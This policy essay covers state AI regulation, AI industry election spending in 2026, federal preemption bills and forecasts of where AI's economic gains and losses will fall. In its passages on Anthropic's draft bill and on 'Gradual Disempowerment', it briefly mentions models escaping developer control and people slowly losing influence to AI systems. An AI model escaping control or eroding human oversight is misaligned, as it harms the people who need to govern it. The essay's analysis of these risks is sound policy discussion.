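California became stricter with AI companies even as the share of its tax that came from technology stock rose from about 10% to 13%. It went from a veto in 2024 to a modest law and a negotiated deal over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and then to a lawsuit in 2026. This suggests that dependence on the companies was not the main influence, but four decisions are too few to settle the matter. The dangers also became much easier to see in those years, and officials may be stricter about disasters that have made the news than about ones that are only possible.

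New York has far fewer AI developers to tax than California. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill stricter than SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's version. So a state can end up with mild rules without depending on AI companies for revenue, perhaps because of national lobbying or a wish for uniform rules. But New York's decision was not independent of California's, because California's compromise gave the companies a model to recommend elsewhere.

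A state's willingness to regulate a company may depend more on how easily the company can leave than on how much tax it pays. Delaware gets a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and they can leave by filing papers, without moving any employees. In 2025, after several well-known companies had left or considered leaving, Delaware made some suits against controlling shareholders harder to win. New York also relied heavily on taxes from Wall Street, but its attorney general led an investigation of misleading stock research that ended in a $1.4 billion settlement in 2003. The banks could not easily have moved their staff, clients and offices elsewhere. California's AI companies look more like those banks, because they depend on engineers who live around San Francisco.

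Internal records would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. If they showed that Newsom's staff asked for estimates of lost revenue before the veto, or softened SB 53 after a company mentioned moving, the state's dependence on the companies would be much harder to deny. Enforcement of SB 53 will also be informative, especially if the state punishes out-of-state developers for violations it overlooks in California companies. The outcome of the OpenAI suit should provide evidence sooner. A small payment and a promise to continue measures the company has already announced would look lenient compared with an order that lets outside inspectors examine its testing.

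## AI money in the 2026 elections and the fight over state AI laws

Congress could pass a law that overrides state AI laws, including California's, so AI companies and their investors care who wins a House seat in Texas or a Senate seat in South Carolina. In 2026 they spent heavily on such races, some to prevent strict regulation and some to encourage it.

### Two networks and their donors

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invested in OpenAI, each gave the network $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president,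 Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic arm in the second quarter of 2026. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check whose money that was. The condition also matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the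 group can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Meta focused on state governments. It funded super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another super PAC for California legislative races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

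Most of these fortunes come from companies in and around San Francisco, though Joe Lonsdale, another backer of Leading the Future, lives in Austin. Some donors want different things at home and elsewhere. Chris Larsen, who helped pay for the campaign against San Francisco's tax on executive pay, also launched a super PAC that supports AI regulation.

Reports often combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, because some of the same investors fund both and the two industries use similar tactics. Together they spent $250 million on the midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to crypto groups and $79 million, spread across 68 House and Senate seats, to AI groups. The most expensive race is weak evidence about AI money, because it was crypto groups that spent $64 million there trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

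### Why the advertisements left out AI

Most advertisements from both networks did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune, and neither did the committees' names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. One advertisement from American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, called Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology investment as a way to defeat China, but not AI.

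AI and data centers are unpopular, so a group that wants light regulation can better help its candidates win by running advertisements about crime or the cost of living. Alliance for a Better Future, a smaller conservative group, ran a Kansas advertisement that did promote AI. The senator it supported lost, though many other Republicans lost that night too.

Voters who see only such advertisements cannot take the donors' aims into account. If Gober votes to override Texas's AI laws, his election will be weak evidence that his district wanted him to.

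### What the money won

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. But primaries are also a sensible place to spend, because few people vote in them and they usually decide who wins a safe seat.

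The side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organizations called, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Competitive races are those that forecasters rated as toss-ups or as leaning only slightly to one side. White's fuller count on November 13 adds a loss in Michigan's 4th District, for at least ten losses in sixteen competitive races.

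AI groups had spent money in nine of the first twelve races:

| Race | AI money, including primaries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
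| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), $612,000 against her | She lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

These sums total about $10 million, roughly a tenth of what crypto and AI groups together spent in the twelve races. The groups that spent this money had opposing aims. Leading the Future backed Graham and Buckhout, who both lost, while Public First backed Marques, who lost, and Ricketts, who won.

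The losses are weak evidence that AI money hurt anyone. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that all seven losing candidates backed by AI groups in these races were Republicans, and that Democrats won control of Congress that night. Most of the seven might have lost without the AI industry's money. South Carolina is the most likely exception, because the Democratic winner, Annie Andrews, made AI an issue by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline".

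The industry's claims of success are no more reliable. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White counts wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was already the favorite and in 10 of 18 competitive races. If Fairshake's money had had no effect and its candidates had won half of the competitive races, it would still have backed winners in 83 of those 92 races, or 90%.

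Leading the Future points to the candidates it has helped elect, whom a spokesperson called "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former employee of the data company Palantir, wrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the race for New York's 12th Congressional District, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win.

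Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. An early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Larsen's super PAC added $3.3 million. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

Bores's loss doesn't clearly show that the attack worked, because he had more than twice as much AI and tech money behind him as Leading the Future spent against him. He had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation. Calvin told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that the backlash had brought Bores to within a few thousand votes of the seat. But Calvin is an ally, and the $15 million from Public First must also have made Bores better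 known.

Leading the Future gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers, so the district will probably send another supporter of AI regulation to Congress. Nobody spent millions attacking him for those positions, which suggests that the group wanted to make an example of the bill's best-known author. White told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that the committees mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

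The race has no obvious lesson for state legislators, because one who writes an AI safety bill may face $8 million in attack spending but may also get $15 million in help.

### Texas, Illinois and Utah

In Texas, at least seven congressional candidates had received more than $2.8 million combined from AI super PACs by mid-March. American Mission supplied over three-quarters of the money and concentrated on open seats with crowded Republican primaries. It spent about $747,000 on Gober, nearly half of the advertising for his campaign, and he won the nomination. Money may matter more in such primaries than in a general election, because voters choose among little-known candidates from the same party. Local newspapers, which could tell voters who is paying, have cut their political coverage most before primaries.

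Candidates do not always share their backers' views. Public First's Republican arm spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a candidate in Harris County. Public First wants states to keep their authority over AI, but Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to write the Trump administration's framework into law.

A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state-level primaries, including legislative races. Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, and leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centers a priority for 2027. State races attract less money than races for Congress, so a million dollars is likely to have more effect there, and the winners will vote on matters that directly affect Meta's costs.

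In Illinois, Leading the Future spent money on congressional races, and crypto groups spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton, who won a Senate seat. The legislature still passed a safety bill for the most advanced AI models in 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The technology industry's large spending evidently did not deter a majority of legislators.

The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate and won. He may have been unusually well placed to do so, and legislators who gave in to similar pressure would be much harder to find.

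### Influence that election results miss

Political scientists disagree about what the spending achieves. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin told The Texas Tribune that AI committees support candidates who already agree with them, to elect "kindred spirits". If so, the committees' influence depends on how many of those candidates win seats they would otherwise have lost, and new members rarely control which bills Congress considers.

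Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, thinks the money also affects lawmakers whom nobody attacks. They know the industry will have money for the next election and may be afraid of angering it. Counts of election wins and losses don't include legislators who quietly drop a bill for this reason. A political committee could therefore have a lot of influence even if most of its candidates in close races lost, though repeated losses should make lawmakers fear it less.

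Election results alone cannot show whether this effect exists, so researchers could also follow legislators who sponsored AI bills before Leading the Future launched. If those facing difficult primaries stopped sponsoring such bills much more often than those who were retiring, fear of the group's money would be a plausible reason.

Companies can also lobby lawmakers after the election, whoever wins. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about two-thirds of what AI super PACs spent on the whole midterm campaign.

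### Failed attempts to override state laws in 2025

Leading the Future mainly wants federal preemption of state AI laws, which can take different forms. Suppose one state requires developers to report a dangerous incident within 3 days, and Congress then sets a national limit of 15 days. If the federal law is a floor, the state can keep its 3-day rule. If it is a ceiling, the state's rule is void and developers there have 15 days. Congress could also freeze state laws without passing a rule of its own, and developers would then have no deadline.

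In May 2025 a House committee proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, which Zweifel-Keegan describes in *Policy analysis*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas promoted a version in the Senate. Anthropic opposed the ban. Its CEO, Amodei, argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban, which could leave nobody supervising it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the budget bill.

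Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in December after objections from a coalition that included state lawmakers from both parties, unions, parents and religious leaders. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

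President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to use some federal broadband money as leverage over states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so to win in court the government has to show that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to override state AI laws.

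### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed combining preemption with protections for children and copyright holders. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed draft, the Great American AI Act.

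Their draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules that state attorneys general could still enforce. It would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

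In some respects these federal rules were stricter than the state laws they would have replaced. A developer that broke them could owe up to $1 million a day, while the maximum penalty for a first violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million in total. But states could not have added to the federal rules for three years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would replace the minimum standards set by state laws with a federal maximum. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had introduced but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

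Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Its requirements vary with a developer's size and include independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Some critics of the June draft welcomed the revision. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

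### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

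Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the models. If they found such a risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition bars companies from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

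Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. That could happen if courts decided that a single demanding test replaced the broader powers officials might otherwise use. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model that gives thousands of people modest help with biological weapons could make a disaster considerably more likely without making any particular attack imminent.

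Anthropic called the preemption wording in its draft bill "not precise enough" and planned to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that circulating a bill tells Congress what a company would accept. Lawmakers who expect to compromise may treat such a draft as the safety side's opening offer and end up with something weaker.

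The draft does not strictly contradict Anthropic's earlier position, since the company had opposed freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" and its draft included some safeguards. The dispute is about whether they are adequate, which a company that would have to obey them is poorly placed to judge.

### One national rule or state experiments

Supporters of a national rule argue that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so fifty sets of requirements add legal costs without making the model much safer. Those costs are hardest on small companies, though the main state safety laws largely exempt them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan also argue that Americans should not have protections "only in a handful of states". And when a large company follows California's rules nationwide because that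 is simpler, people in Ohio live under a law their own legislators had no part in writing.

The patchwork argument overstates how much state laws on the most advanced models differ. New York's law is close to California's, so a developer can use the same documents to comply with much of both. State laws differ more on issues such as child safety and discrimination, which the June draft would mostly have left to the states.

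Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to regulate technology companies. When one state tries a rule, others can copy it or avoid its mistakes, as New York did with California's. State laws also make it harder for an industry to block regulation nationwide, because a bill that fails in California can still pass in Illinois. If federal law barred stricter state rules, a company would need to persuade only Congress and the president.

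A federal floor would give everyone basic protection and let states experiment, but developers would still face different state rules. A federal ceiling is easier to defend if the rules are strict and Congress updates them often. Congress's record on AI gives little reason to expect that, so an expiry date like the three-year limit in the June draft would be an important safeguard.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these bills, and the state laws remained in force. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it lapses in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, but a bill will still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, as well as the signature of a president who wants to override state AI laws.

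## Forecasts of where AI's gains and losses will fall

Voters will judge whichever government regulates AI partly by what AI does to jobs and rents where they live. Robots did the most damage in factory regions. AI can do much of the work of programmers, analysts and clerks, so most of the recent research predicts that it will affect big cities more. But researchers know much more about which jobs AI could change than about which ones will disappear.

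### How to calculate a place's exposure

As with robots, researchers estimate a place's exposure to AI from its mix of local jobs. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* took ratings by OpenAI of how much of each occupation's work a chatbot could affect. It matched 738 occupations to official employment data, multiplied each rating by the number of local people in that occupation, and added up the results:

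exposure = sum over all occupations of (occupation's share of local jobs × share of that occupation's jobs that AI could affect)

A job counts as exposed here if AI could change at least half of its tasks. The table applies the formula to an invented city and an invented county, using four broad groups instead of 738 occupations.

| Kind of work | Exposed share of jobs | Share of jobs in office-heavy city | Share of jobs in factory county |
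|---|---|---|---|
| Office and professional | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Sales and customer service | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| Care, food and other in-person services | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Production, construction and transport | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| **Exposure of the whole place** | | **42%** | **26%** |

Half of the city's jobs are in offices, and these contribute 30 of its 42 points (50% × 60%). The county's factory jobs, which would have made it highly exposed to robots, contribute only 4 points to its exposure to AI.

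The invented figures are close to the real extremes within California of 42.8% in Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, and 26.7% in rural Mono County. Most places differ much less. The average is 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. Toledo and Fort Wayne, two industrial cities in the Midwest, are among the less exposed metropolitan areas.

OpenAI's 2023 ratings describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it that way. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) instead uses records of what people do with Anthropic's model, Claude. It gives tasks that Claude completed with little human input twice the weight of tasks on which Claude worked with a person. Exposure is much lower by this measure, at 14% to 19% of workers in the Democratic-voting counties among the 100 most exposed, but big cities still have the highest exposure. San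 Francisco, Manhattan and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis all rank high.

The results also depend on what "AI" means. Brookings' *How AI will affect American cities*, which predates ChatGPT, listed Detroit and Louisville among the places with high exposure. AI then mostly meant systems that recognized patterns and made predictions, which are useful in factories and warehouses. If AI-controlled robots improve quickly, exposure could shift between places again, and a factory county that looks safe at 26% could turn out to be badly exposed.

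### Why exposure is not job loss

An exposed worker may lose a job to AI or get more done with it. Suppose AI halves the hours an accountant needs for each client. A city with 100 accountants would then need only 80 if lower fees brought in 60% more business, but would still need all 100 if business doubled. Exposure is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure how much demand grows when fees fall.

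National job figures so far show little sign of mass displacement. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than one million people US employers normally lay off each month.

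The layoff count can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. An executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, while a company that stops hiring junior staff has no layoff to announce. Anthropic cites research that found weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A low national unemployment rate could also hide job losses in a few cities.

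There is little local evidence on what happens to places exposed to AI. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang (2024) found employment fell more in US commuting zones with higher AI exposure between 2010 and 2021. But those years came before ChatGPT, and many of the losses were in manufacturing. In their own analysis, Tran and colleagues report that AI exposure raises wages, especially in cities. However, their 120 regions are illustrative and belong to no named country, so the result is not evidence about American places.

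*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks wages within the city using five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. The jobs most exposed to AI were concentrated in Beijing's technology, finance and business districts. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, wages fell by about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure, yet these districts continued to attract highly educated workers. He, Zhao and colleagues think AI made skilled tasks easier for others to do while more graduates competed for the remaining work.

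The study's exposure measure dates from 2018, so the neighborhoods' reaction to ChatGPT could not have affected it. The estimate also held up after controlling for the pandemic, the property slump and the Chinese government's restrictions on technology companies. But wages in the most exposed areas had been falling since 2021. The largest drop, about 17.5%, came in 2023, when OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and Chinese chatbots had only just opened to the public. That seems too fast for AI to be the main cause. By 2024 the effect was smaller, and chance could explain it. The Beijing results illustrate a plausible way AI could hurt an office district, but they aren't good evidence that this has already happened.

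### Where people make AI and where they use it

AI companies and their staff are much more geographically concentrated than jobs exposed to AI. *Mapping the AI economy* (Muro and Methkupally, 2025) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2% of the US population but accounted for 13% of AI-related job postings. AI work had begun to spread to other metropolitan areas, but Brookings still found too many places without significant AI activity.

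*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced AI workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most took 73% of these workers in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. In other fields, the equivalent share was higher, at about 83%. The leading companies also changed more often in AI. In an average year, 73% of the most central US companies kept their position, compared with 91% in other kinds of work.

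That turnover is good for competition but may do little for other places. OpenAI and Anthropic both started in San Francisco and grew to challenge Google. Li and colleagues' data describe companies and end in 2022, so they can't show whether the work itself is moving.

AI skills are also concentrated by occupation. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, collected job advertisements from ten countries and found that about three quarters to four fifths of AI-related vacancies were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is partly because they searched for terms such as "machine learning", which a law firm may leave out of an advertisement even if it expects new staff to use a chatbot every day.

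Investment is spread more widely because so much of it pays for data centers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025. A county can attract some of that spending without having any AI researchers, though it will benefit more from tax revenue than from jobs.

Use of AI is spreading faster than the industry itself. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) measured each state's Claude use per working-age resident. The top five states' share of the total fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. If every state used Claude equally, five states would have about 10%. But the gap was closing more slowly than before, and Anthropic now expects it to last another five to nine years, up from an earlier estimate of two to five. Gaps between countries were growing. These figures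 cover only Claude, so a state whose residents prefer ChatGPT would look as if it were behind.

Cities that use AI equally would not necessarily benefit equally. People who had used Claude for at least six months were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. If practice explains this gap, cities that adopted AI early will stay ahead for some time. But people who get poor results may give up in the first few months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled.

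### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. It divides workers into cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) and everyone else. In the model, AI takes over cognitive tasks, and displaced workers take time to find other work.

| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
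|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Effect on jobs | Unemployment rises 0.1 points | Cognitive employment falls 4% | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes a modest scenario, in which AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and a substantial one, in which it does 12%. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic published the research and sells AI, so it has some interest in people expecting AI to be widely used, though forecasts of high unemployment are unlikely to help sales.

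In the extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Workers' total income would therefore be about the same as without AI (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.594, compared with 0.60), while capital owners would get about 80% more (0.55 × 1.32 = 0.726, compared with 0.40). The geographic distribution of the gains would then depend more on where shareholders live than on where people work.

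The model has no regions. The three forecasts below apply its results, and those of the earlier cases, to places. Their probabilities are a rough editorial judgment, not findings from these studies. They add up to 100% because exactly one outcome will hold at the end of 2030 under the following tests. Office work has shrunk in the hubs if the Bay Area, New York and Seattle together have at least 5% fewer office jobs than at the end of 2026. Otherwise, the gains have spread widely if the Bay Area's share of AI job postings is below 8% and pay has grown at least as fast outside the hubs as in them. If neither test is met, the gains have stayed concentrated.

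### Gains stay concentrated in a few hubs: about 50%

This is the most likely outcome because the reasons for clustering have not gone away, and four years is a short time for a hub to lose its lead. The Bay Area lost many jobs in the dot-com crash of 2000, but it remained the center of the technology industry.

Rents in the hubs would rise faster than the pay of many service workers. As in San Francisco in 2026, the increase would hurt people who had to find a new apartment much more than tenants with rent control. Hub cities and California would collect more tax, but a growing part of it would depend on share prices. Most other places would get cheaper services from AI but little new revenue unless they had data centers.

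Charities and congregations in the hubs would keep losing members to cheaper suburbs. Smaller cities would lose some of the young graduates who might have run a tenants' group or started a news site.

Early signs would include the Bay Area's share of AI job postings staying near 13%, eviction notices rising where AI companies hire, and California's tax revenue from technology companies' stock pay continuing to grow faster than its other income tax revenue. A fall in share prices would not disprove this forecast, since it could severely damage a city's budget without causing the industry to relocate.

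### Office work shrinks in the hubs: about 35%

Hubs have the most office jobs to lose. Suppose cognitive workers earn 65% of all pay in one city and 40% in a factory county. In the extreme scenario, AI lowers their wages by 11.5% and raises other workers' wages by 34%, because the work AI can't do becomes more valuable. If 18% of the cognitive workers are also unemployed, and nobody moves or changes occupation, total pay is about 6% lower in the city and about 9% higher in the county than it would be without AI. That would reverse the pattern of the past forty years, in which hubs did better than factory counties.

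The calculation depends heavily on the 34% raise, which assumes that robots do not improve much. It also leaves out the city's shareholders, whose spending could support many local jobs. But office employment could fall by 5% under much milder conditions, since even the substantial scenario has a national fall of 4%. An ordinary recession could also cause a 5% fall.

Asking rents would fall first, as they rose first in San Francisco's boom. Tenants would benefit only if their pay held up. If graduates kept arriving while wages fell, as He and colleagues describe in Beijing, rents could stay high for a year or two while tenants earned less. House prices could fall less than rents if shareholders kept buying.

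City budgets would suffer quickly because Seattle's JumpStart tax and San Francisco's business taxes depend at least partly on local payroll. Empty offices would also lower property tax revenue. These cities might still host very profitable companies, but would need new ways to tax them.

Communities would probably lose institutions less suddenly than the steel towns did, since few office workers have anything like a union hall. Many graduates would move to find work. Receptionists and claims clerks would have fewer options, and the local groups that could help them would have fewer donors.

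This outcome would affect different voters than robots did. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. Muro and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of jobs those counties have and do not claim that AI changes votes. College graduates also vote more often than other Americans, so they may be harder for politicians to ignore than laid-off factory workers were.

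The clearest early sign would be empty offices while AI companies' revenue is growing. Another would be falling pay in advertisements for office jobs, especially if it did not fall as much in cheaper metropolitan areas. Korinek and colleagues expect the scenarios to differ little before 2028, so the absence of these signs in 2027 would not rule this out.

### Gains spread widely: about 15%

AI could also make location matter less. An accountant in Toledo can buy the same software as one in San Francisco, for the same price, and live in a much cheaper house. Small firms might gain most, because they can't afford to hire specialists in law or marketing.

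Demand for housing would then rise a little in many places instead of a lot in a few. Rents should rise less as a result, especially where builders can add homes. Many counties would collect somewhat more sales and property tax, and few would come to depend on one industry. Graduates who could earn a good living in their hometown would be available to coach teams and sit on school boards.

This is the least likely outcome by 2030, mainly because of timing. If Anthropic's estimate is right, states will not use its model equally until sometime between 2031 and 2035, and profits will still go to companies in a few cities. Earlier technologies that seemed to make distance irrelevant, such as email and cheap video calls, did not stop the technology industry from clustering. This outcome would become more likely if gaps in use between states started closing faster again and pay rose in smaller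 cities that had no data center or AI company.

### When governments and companies need people's work less

A longer-term worry applies to all three outcomes. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies will neglect most people once AI can do their jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Both arguments depend on several premises, some much better supported than others.

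According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people because people have two kinds of control over them. Explicit control includes voting and choosing what to buy, while implicit control comes from institutions needing people's work. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to build schools, and a company that needs engineers has to treat them well.

This is at least partly true. Steelworkers lost most of their influence when the mills stopped needing them. But governments also spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. American retirees pay little tax on wages, yet politicians rarely cut their pensions, because retirees vote. Drago and Laine accept that votes give governments a second reason to care about people, so the disagreement is over how much votes can achieve alone.

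The next premise is that AI will replace most human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over the new tasks as well. They note that labor's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Even in the extreme scenario, it is still 45% in 2030, so the premise will probably not hold by then. But that scenario assumes little progress in robotics, and a forecast for 2030 is little guide to 2045. AI has been improving too quickly for the premise to be dismissed.

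People may always prefer a human teacher or nurse, but Drago and Laine argue that this preference creates jobs only if someone pays for them. They add that a government with no need for skilled workers has less reason to fund schools. They assume that schools exist mainly to produce workers, but parents also vote to fund schools because they love their children.

If most income goes to the owners of AI, governments will have to get more of their revenue from AI companies, almost as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%. Without AI, national income is 100, and the government collects 15 from wages and 6 from capital, for a total of 21. In the extreme scenario, national income is 132, and the government collects 14.9 from wages and 10.9 from capital, for a total of 25.7. Revenue rises by 23% without any change in tax rates, and the share that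 comes from capital rises from 29% to 42%.

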